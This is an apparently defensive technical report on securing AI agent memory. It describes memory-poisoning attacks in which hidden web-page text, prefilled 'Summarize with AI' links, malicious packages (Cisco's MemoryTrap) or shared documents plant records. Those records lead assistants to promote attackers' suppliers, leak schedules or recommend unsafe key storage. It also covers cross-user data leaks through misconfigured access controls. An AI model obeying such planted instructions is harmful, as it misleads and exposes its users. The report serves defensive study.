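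Forcepoint, a security company, used a travel assistant to show that a web page can plant a record in an agent's memory. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes how a browser tool downloaded a page and another program extracted its visible and hidden text, which the model received as a single passage. The assistant saved a fake travel provider as a useful fact and recommended it when the user later asked for advice.

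### How long a planted record keeps working

Most of these tests use one follow-up question that matches the planted record. In the newest study, Yang and colleagues instead followed agents through 155 series of ordinary office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, each with up to 60 sessions. The planted text appeared once, usually in the first session, in the result of a tool the agent called. The researchers recorded what happened in every later session, mainly with GPT-5.6-Luna, and compared five open-source memory systems.

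| Memory system | Planted text reached the store | Runs with at least one affected later task | The same, after researchers adapted the text to the system | The same, with a memory of about 48 earlier conversations and mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 99% | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | 98% | 39% | 67% | 45% |

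Four of the five systems saved the text almost every time, so the differences come mostly from what happened afterwards. Graphiti kept the full text but returned short facts to the agent, and in one banking run that the researchers inspected, those facts left out the planted instruction. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts before saving, which may have removed some of the planted text. These systems seem to have gained some protection from steps their designers added for other reasons.

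The last column also mixes tasks from different areas, so the two right-hand columns don't isolate the effect of existing memory. Even so, success fell for every system when the researchers added the earlier conversations to the mixed tasks. In that setting, the planted text affected at most 5% of later tasks. With Memora, however, it still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs, and a record that redirects payments can do harm by affecting a single task.

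After the researchers adapted the attack text, attacks on all five systems succeeded more often in later tasks than in the session where the agent first read the text. With A-MEM, attacks succeeded in 19% of those first sessions and 44% of later tasks. An administrator who monitored only the first session would miss most of the damage.

The planted text also spread within memory. An agent would act on the text, save an account of what it did and later retrieve that account. In 37% to 63% of the cases where the text came back in a later task, it came at least partly from these newer records. Deleting the original record would leave them in place, as in the loop that Wang and colleagues described.

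*MemPoison* (2026) also reports that poisoning stays effective across memory systems and across both open-weight and closed models. The rates in all these studies depend heavily on the choice of later tasks, which is one reason the 60% from Torres and colleagues is so far above the 5% from Yang and colleagues. Torres and colleagues asked for exactly what the planted record concerned, while Yang and colleagues counted every task that followed.

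### Links that write the user's request

An attacker can also get the user to submit the text. Many AI assistants accept links that open a new conversation with a request already filled in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were putting such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button produces a summary, but the filled-in request also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning.

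Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools and website plug-ins, marketed as a way to get an AI to cite a site more often, generate the buttons, so a website owner doesn't need to know how memory works.

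AWS's rule of extracting facts and preferences only from users' messages helps against text planted in web pages, but it would not exclude a request filled in by a link, because that request arrives as a user's message. Google and Microsoft also give special treatment to explicit requests to remember something. The purchasing assistant is open to this attack only if its web page accepts requests from links. If it does, Velden could put such a link in a button beside its glove prices, and Ruth would only need to click it.

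Microsoft counted attempts to plant memories but did not count how many succeeded. It found that the effect differed between assistants and changed over time, and it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot. Its account of a finance chief who signs a large cloud contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. The count does show that legitimate companies have tried to change what other people's assistants remember.

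### Cases outside the laboratory

Cisco's researchers found a way to tamper with the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and named it MemoryTrap. The attack begins when a user asks the agent to set up a project downloaded from the internet and accepts its offer to install the software packages the project needs. Installing a package can run code on the user's computer, which attackers have long exploited. In MemoryTrap, this code overwrote the agent's memory files for every project and changed its general settings, so the effects persisted after restarts and reached unrelated work.

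The version that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of those files into the system prompt, where the model treats text as instructions from a trusted source. The researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep a secret access key. It recommended putting the key in the project's source code, advised against the safer alternatives and gave no warning. The researchers demonstrated this on their own set-up, with no outside victim.

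Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which Cisco says greatly reduces the problem. Anthropic did not treat the ability to change the files as a flaw. It considers the user of a computer and any program running under the user's account fully trusted, and it holds users responsible for checking what they install.

MemoryTrap makes writing directly to the memory store seem more plausible than it does in *AgentPoison*. The attacker gained access to the store only when the user approved an installation. The purchasing assistant's records are on a hosted platform, so a package on Ruth's laptop couldn't overwrite them without login details for the store. A developer's computer at the software firm might well contain those details.

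Microsoft describes a hypothetical delayed attack on an office assistant, which draws on cases that Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror reported to the company's security response centre. A user opens a shared document with hidden instructions, and the assistant reads it but does nothing unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions. The assistant then changes its memory, and the attacker starts receiving updates to the user's schedule.

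In this case, the delay comes before the memory changes. An investigator who looked up the change would find it beside a harmless message, several days after the assistant read the document that caused it. Linking the change to the document would require a log that also recorded what the assistant had read earlier.

There is little public evidence of losses from poisoned memories, and neither Microsoft nor Cisco names an organisation that lost money or data this way. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, said in November 2026 that it was still mainly researchers demonstrating the technique and that attackers were not yet using it widely, according to IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*. He thinks this gives companies time to prepare.

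The absence of reported losses is weak evidence that none have occurred. Kasabji notes that an attack may leave no malware, stolen password or hijacked account for ordinary security tools to find. Rob O'Connor, a security chief at the technology company Insight, warns that the effects on purchasing recommendations or payments may appear only weeks or months later. To find the cause, Company A would then have to connect an unusual order with a web page its assistant read in an earlier session.

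## Tying each memory to an identity and granting access to it

Each platform files a user's records under a label, and the label protects Ruth only if every request carries the right one. A team assessing any design should first find out which program supplies Ruth's user ID when the assistant fetches her records, and whether a caller could supply Omar's instead. Separate memories would have blocked the poisoning attack that Dong and colleagues ran through ordinary requests, since it needs users to share a store, but they give little protection if a caller can choose whose memory to write to.

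### Three identifiers in one request

Ruth's request involves a conversation ID, a user ID and the assistant's own service identity. The conversation ID is new for each conversation, while her user ID stays the same. The service identity is the account that the software firm's backend (the server program that runs the assistant) uses to call the platform, and it is the same for every user.

Microsoft warns against using one identifier for both the conversation and the user. If the firm filed memories under the conversation ID, the agent could not retrieve Ruth's delivery day in her next conversation. If the firm used her user ID as the conversation ID, two conversations she had open at once would merge.

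Ruth signs in through a login service, which issues a token to the assistant's web application, usually using the OAuth and OpenID Connect standards. The token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed text containing claims such as "sub" (subject), which holds Ruth's ID at that login service. The signature lets the backend detect a forged or altered token, so Ruth can't edit her token to pass as Omar.

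In the simplest design, that protection ends at the backend, which checks Ruth's token, then calls the memory service under its own service identity and passes her user ID as an ordinary value. According to AWS's *Authenticate end users to Memory with OAuth*, AgentCore Memory can't verify which user a request is for with this design, and nothing at the memory layer stops a request for one user from reading another's data.

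This can go wrong without an attacker. If the backend keeps the current user's ID in a variable that all requests share, and Ruth and Omar press Enter in the same second, Omar's ID could overwrite Ruth's. The assistant would then have Company B's negotiated Carrow prices in its input when it answered Ruth.

### What Amazon's access policies can test

AWS controls access to its services through Identity and Access Management (IAM), a system of policies. Each policy lists the operations a principal may perform on particular resources, and can set conditions on the request. For AgentCore Memory, a condition can test the actor ID, the session ID, the namespace or the extraction strategy. An example in AWS's guide lets a caller search only the namespace `summaries/agent1/` and the namespaces beneath it.

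The available conditions differ from one operation to the next, as AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock Agentcore* shows.

| Memory operation | What an IAM condition can test |
|---|---|
| Create, read, list or delete logged events | Actor and session |
| List a user's sessions | Actor |
| Search or list memory records | Namespace and strategy |
| Create or update records in a batch | Namespace |
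| Fetch or delete one record by its ID | None of these |
| Delete records in a batch | None of these |
| List all actors | None of these |

The operations in the last three rows leave a gap in per-user access control. A role that may fetch single records can fetch any record in that memory resource if it has the record's ID, whoever the record is about. A role that may delete records in a batch can delete anyone's. The purchasing assistant mostly needs to search, so the firm can leave these operations out of the assistant's role and give them to a separate administrative role.

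The example in the AWS guide uses a condition called `namespacePath` to cover a whole branch of namespaces, but the AWS reference list doesn't include it. A team that relies on this condition should confirm that it takes effect.

A bigger limitation is that an IAM policy can describe only callers that have an AWS identity, and Ruth doesn't have one. She signed in with OAuth, and the backend makes every memory request under its own role. Since that role serves every buyer, its policy has to allow every buyer's actor ID. A condition narrow enough to keep Omar's records out of Ruth's session would also stop the assistant from serving Omar.

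IAM conditions work better for callers with a fixed job. The firm could give a monthly reporting program a role that lets it read only the namespace for summaries and write nothing.

### How a missing slash opens a colleague's records

Suppose two employees have the actor IDs Alice and Alicea. A developer sets the namespace template to `/actors/{actorId}`, so the platform files their records under `/actors/Alice` and `/actors/Alicea`. To grant access to all of Alice's records, including any at deeper levels, the developer writes a rule that allows `/actors/Alice*`, where the asterisk matches any characters or none. The rule also grants access to Alicea's records, because the asterisk matches the final "a" in `/actors/Alicea`.

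AWS advises ending every namespace with a slash, as in the template `/actors/{actorId}/`. The access rule needs the slash too, because `/actors/Alice*` matches Alicea's records as well as Alice's, while `/actors/Alice/*` matches only Alice's. If the rule has the slash but the stored path doesn't, Alice loses access to her own records, which someone will notice.

Many companies use numbers as user IDs, and these share prefixes more often than names like Alice and Alicea do. If the firm numbered its buyers from 1 to 999, a rule for `/actors/1*` would open the records of buyer 1, buyers 10 to 19 and buyers 100 to 199, which is 111 people in total.

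A sample configuration in Classmethod's *Strands Agents' AgentCore Memory Session Manager is convenient* also omits the final slash, using `/facts/{actorId}`. This is harmless while every rule and search uses exact matching, but it leaks records when one of them matches by prefix. Anthropic avoids the problem in its function for listing memories, where a path filter must end with a slash and matches whole segments. A filter for `/notes/` therefore doesn't return files in `/notes-archive/`.

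### Checking the user's token at a gateway

In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) announced a way to check the end user's identity outside the application's code. The firm puts an AgentCore Gateway, a managed entry point, in front of the memory store, and the backend sends the gateway each memory request with Ruth's token attached. According to AWS's *Access AgentCore Memory through a gateway*, the gateway validates the token, identifies the requested memory operation and evaluates the firm's policies. If they allow the request, the gateway forwards it to the memory service.

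The firm writes these policies in Cedar, an open-source policy language. The gateway refuses a request unless some policy permits it, and a policy that forbids a request overrides any that permits it. The main rule in AWS's *Fine-grained access control for Memory* requires the actor ID in the request to equal the "sub" claim in the token. With checks for missing fields added, the condition looks like this:

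```
principal.hasTag("sub") &&
context has input && context.input has actorId &&
context.input.actorId == principal.getTag("sub")
```

The first line checks that the token has a "sub" claim, the second checks that the request has an actor ID, and the third compares the two. If Ruth's claim is `ruth-71` and a bug puts `omar-20` in the request, the comparison fails and the gateway refuses the request. The same happens if a prompt injection leads the agent to ask for Omar's conversation log, because the token sent with the request is still Ruth's.

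This works only if the gateway has such a policy. AWS points out that a valid token alone doesn't limit what a caller can reach. If a firm set up only the OAuth login, it would confirm that Ruth was a real user but let her token open every actor's memory.

The actor rule works only for operations on the event log, where a request includes an actor ID. A search for long-term records specifies a namespace instead, so the firm needs a second rule that compares the requested namespace with the caller's own namespace path. The login service has to issue a claim containing that path. If the firm applied the actor rule to searches, the gateway would refuse them all because they have no actor ID to compare. AWS doesn't report this mistake when someone creates the policy, and it recommends a trial in log-only mode first. If the firm instead permits searches without any condition, the mistake is harder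 to notice, because the assistant works normally even though any user's token can search every user's records.

A request to fetch or delete one record has a memory ID and a record ID in its path, but no actor or namespace. A policy therefore has no owner to compare with the token. The firm can block end users from these operations, or write its own check in a gateway interceptor, which is custom code that the gateway runs on each request.

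The rule on logging events deserves the most attention if the namespace template includes the actor ID, because the platform extracts records from events and files them under the actor ID that arrived with each event. If the backend logs Omar's message under Ruth's ID, the platform stores his preferences as her records, and every later read check will treat them as hers.

Many existing stores use the firm's own user numbers as actor IDs, and these rarely match the login service's "sub" values. AWS suggests having the login service issue an extra claim with the firm's number and comparing against that, so the stored data doesn't have to change. The firm can also isolate by namespace, if each user already has one. Otherwise it can use the "sub" value for new events and records, but AWS expects older data to stay under the old IDs. While both schemes were in use, a strict rule would cut Ruth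 off from her older records.

A token can also represent the agent itself. Its "sub" then identifies the assistant, so the rule no longer separates Ruth from Omar. This is most likely to happen in unattended work. In the sample set-up in AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth*, a user's token lasts 60 minutes by default, so a nightly job that reorders Ruth's gloves would need some other way to prove that it acts for her. A developer in a hurry may give the job an identity that can read everyone's memory.

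### Routes around the gateway

The gateway's policies can govern 12 memory operations. They can't govern the three batch operations, which create, update or delete several records at once, because the policy engine can't evaluate each record in a batch separately. If a maintenance program sends ten corrections in one request, nine for Ruth's records and one for Omar's, the gateway can't allow the nine and refuse the one. The firm can use IAM to allow or refuse a batch operation as a whole. It can also restrict batch creates and updates by namespace, but not batch deletes. It is safest to keep all three operations away from the assistant and reserve them for a maintenance role that few people can use.

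The direct route to the memory service also stays open after the firm adds a gateway. If the backend's old role can still call the service, a bug or an intruder can bypass the Cedar policies. The firm can close this route by attaching a policy to the memory store itself, which AWS calls a resource-based policy. The gateway adds its own identifier to each request it forwards, and the policy can refuse requests without that identifier. A policy that checks only for the gateway's role is weaker, because anyone who can assume that role would pass.

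Adding a gateway can also make existing IAM rules ineffective. Suppose a policy denies a support engineer access to Ruth's actor ID, and the engineer connects through a gateway that forwards requests under its own role. AWS warns that in this mode the memory service never evaluates rules about the original caller, so the denial has no effect. If the caller has an AWS identity, the firm can choose a mode that forwards it. Requests from users who sign in with OAuth can only be forwarded under the gateway's role, so the firm has to rewrite its per-user rules in Cedar.

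### Google's conditions on the scope

Google sets access rules for a project, the container in which a customer groups its cloud resources. According to Google Cloud's *Control access to Memory Bank with IAM Conditions*, these rules apply to all memories in the project, so a role without a condition covers both Ruth's and Omar's records. An administrator can narrow the role by adding a condition on a record's scope, which is a set of labels such as `userId: ruth`.

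Small differences in a condition's wording change who gets access. The table applies five kinds of condition from Google's guide to four invented records. The last belongs to a colleague whose user ID is "ruthven".

| Condition on the scope | `userId: ruth` | `userId: ruth`, `source: email` | `userId: omar`, `shared: false` | `userId: ruthven` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is exactly `userId: ruth` | Yes | No | No | No |
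| Contains `userId: ruth` | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Has a label called `shared` | No | No | Yes | No |
| `userId` starts with "ruth" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| `userId` is "ruth" or "omar" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The exact match is the strictest condition, but if the firm later added a label to new records, Ruth's assistant would stop finding them. The condition on a label's name ignores its value, so Omar's record is open to the group even though its `shared` label is set to "false". Google's own example likewise gives an engineering group full read and write access to any record with a label called `public_access_flag`, even if the flag is "false". The prefix condition has the same problem as in the Alice example, and a fixed ending on every user ID, such as a slash, would solve it here too.

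Google recommends positive conditions, which state what a scope must contain, over negative ones. Suppose the firm tries to keep a developer out of Omar's records by requiring that the scope not equal `userId: omar`. Omar's record in the table has a second label, so its scope doesn't equal `userId: omar` and the developer can open it. The condition also lets the developer open the records of every user who joins later.

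The developer may even gain access to resources that aren't memories. Google treats resources that don't support this attribute as having an empty scope, which also differs from Omar's. If the role includes permissions for those resources, the condition therefore lets the developer use them. A positive condition fails safely in this situation because looking up a `userId` that doesn't exist causes an error, and Google denies access on errors.

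To limit this risk, Google provides three roles that contain only memory permissions. Viewers can read memories and their revisions. Editors can create, change, delete and generate memories and roll back revisions, but the role doesn't let them read memories. The third role combines both. A program that only feeds conversation logs into memory could use the editor role, so an intruder who took over the program could plant records but not use that role to read Ruth's.

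Conditions don't work for operations that span several scopes, such as ListMemories and PurgeMemories. A principal that needs these operations must have a role without a condition, which applies to the whole project. If the firm builds a support screen on ListMemories to show Ruth's records, the screen's identity can also read Omar's, and only the screen's code keeps the two users' records separate. A clean-up job that purges a former employee's records needs an identity that could delete everyone's. The firm should give these tools their own identities, so that the assistant's identity can keep its conditions.

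Google's examples grant access to individual accounts or to groups. A policy can name at most 1,500 principals, and Google suggests using groups to manage this limit. However, the same condition applies to every member of a group, and the examples compare the scope only with fixed values, so they can't restrict each member to their own records. The firm will probably call Memory Bank under one service account that can reach every buyer's scope. Its own code then has to choose the right scope for each request, as on AWS without the gateway.

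### Microsoft's user ID header

In Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service, a developer who attaches memory to an agent can set the scope to `{{$userId}}`, which the service replaces with the current user's ID. The service takes this ID from the `x-memory-user-id` request header, which is meant for backends that call the service on behalf of end users. If the header is missing, the service uses the caller's tenant ID and object ID from Entra, Microsoft's login service.

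So whoever can set the header chooses whose memory the agent opens. The outcomes below follow from Microsoft's description.

| Who calls Foundry | Value of the header | Memory that the agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's browser, with her Entra token | None | Ruth's |
| Ruth's browser, with her Entra token | Omar's ID | Omar's |
| The backend, under its own identity | Ruth's ID, taken from her verified token | Ruth's |
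| The backend, under its own identity | Whatever the browser sent | Whichever user the browser named |
| The backend, under its own identity | None | One memory shared by all users |

The second row assumes that the firm files Omar's records under the ID in the header and that Ruth can call the service directly. Microsoft's explanation of scope does not describe a check that the caller may act for the named user. The situation in the last row can happen by accident. If the backend omits the header, the service falls back to the caller's Entra identity, which is the backend's own. The service then stores every buyer's preferences together under that identity, while the assistant still appears to remember things.

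Only the firm's backend should be able to set this header. The backend should discard any value sent by a browser and write its own from the token it has just verified. Ruth's account at Company A should not have permission to call the Foundry project directly. If the backend can't establish who the user is, it should refuse the request or run the agent without memory.

AWS has a similar header for its agent runtime, which the runtime uses when an agent needs login tokens on a user's behalf. AWS does not verify the value and relies on the caller to supply the right one, but the caller needs a separate permission, `InvokeAgentRuntimeForUser`, to send it. AWS recommends granting this permission only to trusted principals, explicitly denying it where nobody needs it, and logging which principal sent which user ID. The firm could follow the logging advice on Foundry by having its backend record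 Ruth's verified identity next to each header value it sends.

An earlier version of Microsoft's guide described only the login token as the source of the placeholder. A firm that reviewed its design against that version should review it again, because the header now takes precedence over the token.

Programs can also call Microsoft's memory store directly, without going through the agent. They must state the scope in each request, and the service doesn't work out the user's identity. Any program allowed to make these calls can therefore name any scope. Microsoft recommends role-based access in production and allows key-based access where roles aren't feasible. A shared key doesn't identify a person, so the firm would have even less evidence of who opened Ruth's memory.

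The scope can also be a fixed value, such as "user_123" in Microsoft's sample code. If a developer copies the sample without changing that value, all users share a single memory.

### Anthropic's choice of store

Anthropic's design has no user ID to check. A memory store belongs to a workspace, where a customer firm keeps its agents and data, and the firm's code attaches particular stores when it creates a session. An entry in the firm's own database links Ruth's account to the ID of her store. If that entry is wrong, the agent gets the whole of somebody else's store.

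The limits are firmer once a session starts. Anthropic doesn't allow anyone to add or remove a store during a session, and the agent's directory contains only the attached stores. If a supplier's web page contained an instruction to open Omar's preferences, the assistant would find no such file in Ruth's session.

The agent's access to each store is either `read_write` (the default) or `read_only`. The platform enforces `read_only` in the file system, so any attempt to write fails. An instruction such as "do not change this file" works only if the model follows it, and a prompt injection may cause the model to ignore it.

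The default access setting matters most for shared stores. Suppose the firm attaches Company A's purchasing rules to every session without specifying access. Velden's hidden text would then need to mislead the assistant only once, in any employee's session, to add a line naming Velden as an approved supplier. Because changes sync across sessions that share a store, a colleague's assistant could read that line the same afternoon. If the rules were attached as `read_only`, the hidden text could at worst change Ruth's own store, which the assistant must be able to write to.

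Anthropic's access setting applies to the agent in a session. Developers can also edit memories through the programming interface or the web console, so the firm must also control who can use those. A company that runs sessions on its own machines should check the `read_only` setting separately, because a worker program downloads a copy of each store and keeps it in sync instead of attaching the live directory.

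### Default identities with too much access

A careful rule for Ruth's records doesn't protect them if another identity in the same account can read the whole store. In 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published reports on such identities on two platforms.

Unit 42's *Double Agents* examined Agent Engine, Google's service for running agents. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that requested credentials from Google's metadata service, which gives running programs information about their environment. The agent received the credentials of a service agent, an account that Google manages and, at the time, assigned by default. These credentials let the researchers read all the data in every storage bucket in the customer's project and download private software images belonging to Google.

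The default token's scope also covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but by default the account lacked the further permissions needed to open them. Unit 42 carried out this attack in a controlled environment, although the title of the OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026) sounds like it describes real attacks.

Unit 42 doesn't describe a test of Memory Bank, but its finding is still relevant to memory. Companies often keep exported conversations and uploaded files in storage buckets, and anyone who can read those files can learn much of what the memory store contains. Google has since revised its documentation and recommends that customers replace the default account with their own account that has only the permissions the agent needs. Google also changed the deployment process, so the researchers' original code may no longer work.

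Unit 42 studied the AgentCore starter toolkit, a command-line tool that developers used to set up an agent, its memory store and its IAM role in one step. The role it created allowed memory operations on every memory store in the AWS account, so any agent with this role could read or alter another agent's memory if it had that store's ID.

That ID was the only obstacle, but the same role allowed the agent to download the software image of any other agent in the account. The researchers downloaded one and found the memory ID in a text file inside. An attacker who took over a forgotten demonstration agent at the software firm could follow the same steps to plant a record in the purchasing assistant's memory. Calls made with the role go directly to the memory service, so the gateway's policies wouldn't stop this unless the firm had also attached a policy that accepts only the gateway's requests.

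Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS in November 2025 and published its findings in April 2026, a date given in SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*. AWS did not dispute the finding. It told the researchers that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. The warning helps teams that read it before launch, but a prototype's role can easily stay in place after launch, so if an assistant began as a prototype, it is worth checking which role it runs under today.

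### Library code that writes under other IDs

A strict policy can also fail because of software the firm didn't write. AWS publishes a software kit with a component that saves an agent's conversations to AgentCore Memory. In issue 196 on the kit's public tracker, *AgentCoreMemorySessionManager Requires access to all actor_id prefixes*, ian-norris-ncino describes configuring this component with one actor ID, `tenant123/user456`, and writing an IAM policy that allowed only that ID. AWS refused the component's requests because, for some operations, the component used its own actor IDs, which began with `agent_` or `session_`.

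The policy correctly denied access, which broke the component. A developer under pressure to get the assistant working would likely clear the error by allowing every ID that begins with `agent_` or `session_`. That rule isn't tied to any user, so Ruth's session could then reach the data that the component had saved under those prefixes for Omar.

The same mismatch would also break a gateway rule that compares the actor ID with "sub", since `session_` followed by a session number never equals a user's claim. Before writing the policy, the firm can log the actor IDs that its installed version of the kit sends, and it should repeat this after each upgrade because later versions may behave differently.

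### What each platform enforces outside the application's code

The table summarises the vendors' documentation, which describes how the controls should behave. Amazon has two rows because the gateway is optional.

| Platform | What the platform itself checks | What the firm's code or settings must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, direct access | Whether the calling role may use an operation, with limits on actor, session or namespace for most operations | Which user each request is for |
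| Amazon, through a gateway with policies | Whether the actor ID or namespace in the request matches the user's token | Sending the right user's token, closing the direct route, restricting batch operations and single-record access |
| Google Memory Bank | Whether the calling account may use records with a given scope | Which user's scope to request, and any tool that lists or purges memories |
| Microsoft Foundry (preview) | The caller's Entra identity, when the scope is `{{$userId}}` and the request has no user ID header | The header's value, and the scope in direct calls to the store |
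| Anthropic (beta) | That the agent reaches only attached stores and can't write to `read_only` ones | Which store belongs to which user, and setting `read_only` on shared stores |

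## Keeping client companies and teams apart, and sharing memory on purpose

Sooner or later a request will carry the wrong user ID or run under a role that allows too much. How much it exposes depends on how the software firm divides its storage. If one store holds both companies' records, the request could show Ruth the prices that Company B negotiated with Carrow. If each company has its own store, the same mistake is more likely to show her a colleague's delivery days.

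### Three ways to divide the storage

AWS calls resources that clients share a pool and resources that serve one client a silo. AWS News Feed's *Building multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) summarizes the advice as silos for work with strict compliance requirements, pools for many small clients, and a "bridge" that mixes the two. With a bridge, the firm could run one copy of the assistant for everyone but keep a separate memory store for each company.

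In a fully pooled design, all users share one store and only the scope separates them. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports flexible namespace variables* announced that developers can build namespaces from up to five custom labels, such as tenant or team. Ruth's records could then be stored under `/companyA/laboratory/ruth/`. That path alone does not restrict access. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Organizing Agents' memory at scale*, which reposts an AWS article, describes namespaces as logical groupings and explains that a search can start at any level. A search from `/companyA/` covers all of Ruth's colleagues. One that starts a level higher would also cover Omar, unless an access policy blocks it.

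Pooling costs the least to run, but one client's heavy use can slow the others down. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* recommends limiting each client's request rate at the point where requests enter the system.

If each company has its own store, a missing user filter exposes only colleagues' records. Someone at another company could reach Omar's records only if the request also used the wrong store ID. Suppose the firm scopes records by user ID on Foundry and its backend sends Omar to Company A's store by mistake. He finds nothing there because the store has no records under his ID. The assistant then starts saving his preferences in that store, which is still a breach but a smaller one.

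Separate stores in one account share its administrators and roles. The role that Unit 42 found in AWS's starter toolkit gave access to every memory store in the account, so a separate account for each company would have contained it, but separate stores would not. On Google's platform, the equivalent of an account is a project. If each company had its own project, a support screen that lists memories would show only one company's records.

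Separate accounts don't protect against mistakes in whatever they share. A shared login page might send Omar to Company A's account, or the firm might release the same faulty update to every account on the same day.

An account for each company usually comes with its own encryption key. In AgentCore Memory, according to AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, the firm can set a key that it controls when it creates a memory store. The key is set per store, so giving each company its own key requires at least one store per company. If Company A leaves, the firm can disable Company A's key and make its stored records unreadable without affecting Company B's. The key also protects the records if someone copies the underlying storage, but it doesn't protect against a wrong user ID, because the memory service decrypts records for any caller with permission to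 read them.

| Design | What one mistake can expose | What it costs | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store, a scope per user | Any user's records at any client | Least to run, but clients compete for capacity | Many small clients, or a tool inside one company, with little confidential data |
| One store per client | Colleagues' records, or another client's if a role covers the whole account | Creating each store and tracking which client it belongs to | Clients that compete or negotiate their own prices |
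| One account and key per client | Usually one client's records | Deploying, updating and monitoring everything once per client | A few large clients, regulated data, or a contract that demands it |

Company A and Company B buy the same goods from the same supplier at different prices, so the firm should at least give each its own memory store. AWS is less cautious about pooling clients in a shared store. Its *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants* demonstrates a pool with healthcare agents that serve several clinics and hospitals, where software has to keep the patients' data apart.

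Classmethod's *Building Multi-tenant SaaS Agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a report on an AWS conference session, describes a software company that gives premium customers silos and puts basic customers in a pool. This is a sensible way to recover the cost of the silos, but a customer's plan is a poor guide to how confidential its data is. A five-person company on the basic plan may have more to lose from a leaked price than a large company on the premium plan.

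### How quotas tempt teams to share scopes

Foundry's quotas determine part of the design. Besides the limit of 100 scopes per store, Microsoft listed limits in June 2026 of 10,000 memories per scope, 1,000 searches a minute and 1,000 updates a minute. These are preview limits, so the firm should check them again before it builds anything.

Suppose the assistant has 2,500 users, each with their own scope. At 100 scopes per store, the firm needs at least 25 stores. If Company A has 1,450 users and Company B has 1,050, keeping them apart takes 15 stores for A and 11 for B, only one more than the minimum. But if the same 2,500 users belonged to 125 clients with 20 users each, giving each client its own store would take 125 stores, each 80% empty.

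Microsoft also advises a dedicated store for each agent, so adding a second assistant for travel bookings would double the number of stores. In Microsoft's sample code, an agent's memory tool is set to use one store. The firm would therefore need a separate agent definition for each store, identical except for the store name, and a directory that maps each user to the right agent.

The shortcut gives a scope to each team instead of each person. With 25 people to a team, 2,500 users need only 100 scopes, which fit in one store. The limit on memories still allows each person 400 records. Nothing breaks, and the assistant still seems to remember people, but the search for Ruth's "usual gloves" covers 24 colleagues' records as well as hers, and consolidation may merge her delivery day with somebody else's.

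The 10,000-memory limit rarely matters for a single person, since Ruth would have to generate 40 records every working day for a year to reach it. The search limit is more likely to cause trouble because Foundry searches for relevant memories at each turn. If all 2,500 users sent one message in the same minute, the assistant would need 2,500 searches, against a limit of 1,000. It is unclear from Microsoft's list whether that limit applies to each store or to a whole project. If it covers the project, adding stores won't help.

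### Why the tenant filter must come before the ranking

Similarity search returns the closest records it is allowed to consider, whoever they belong to. When Ruth asks what Carrow charges for gloves, the closest match in a pooled store may well be Omar's note of Company B's price. The answer would look normal because it would name the right supplier and product and give a believable price. The risk is greatest between competitors, because companies in the same trade store the most similar records.

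Suppose the search returns three records, and the three closest to Ruth's question are Omar's. Software that removes other companies' records after the search would return nothing to her, even though the record with her price ranks fourth. If the software filters during the search, it ranks only Company A's records, and Ruth's comes first. Returning ten records instead of three would help only until Company B had enough notes about gloves to fill all ten places.

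Jeremy Daly's *Context Engineering for Commercial Agent Systems*, which draws on work for a software platform with hundreds of business customers, also calls for filtering before ranking. Daly's sample code stops with an error if a request has no tenant ID, so a bug that loses the ID makes the search fail instead of letting it run across every client.

Checking who owns the records after a search can still stop a leak, but only if the check runs before the model sees them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users, called MemLeak, in which pooled search returned other users' entries. Separate stores, a filter on the owner, and an ownership check on the returned records each blocked the leak. Liu (2026) points out in *Authorization Before Context* that removing a fact from the reply cannot undo the model having read it. By then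 the assistant might already have quoted Company B's price in an email to Carrow.

Asking the model to keep the records apart is unreliable. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested agents shared by several users, with labels showing which information suited each task and who was allowed to see it. Better system design reduced the leaks, but even leading models failed to restrict information reliably to the authorised users. *AIM* (2026) enforces access in the search index instead of leaving the decision to the model, so one user's private records can't come up in another user's search.

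### Leaks in working memory software

A filter can also let through records it should block. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that some of them built. They set up four groups of six agents within one customer's account. One agent in each group saved two secrets, one for its group and one for itself, and all 24 agents then searched for all eight. Of the 192 searches, 164 should not have found the secret, but 72 of those (44%) did, even though each search specified the agent's own group. The service also missed the secret in 4 of the 28 searches that should have found it.

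Fetching a record by its ID had a separate flaw. The service correctly identified the calling agent but then checked only the customer, so an agent without permission to read other groups' records could fetch one if it had the ID. The team fixed this the next day, and in a repeat test the service refused all 36 such requests.

A different test of the same service found no leaks in 80 searches from outside a group, so a customer who ran only that test would have thought the groups were separate. Margalit and colleagues ran their tests from a single customer's account and did not measure isolation between customers, which they expect the service to enforce.

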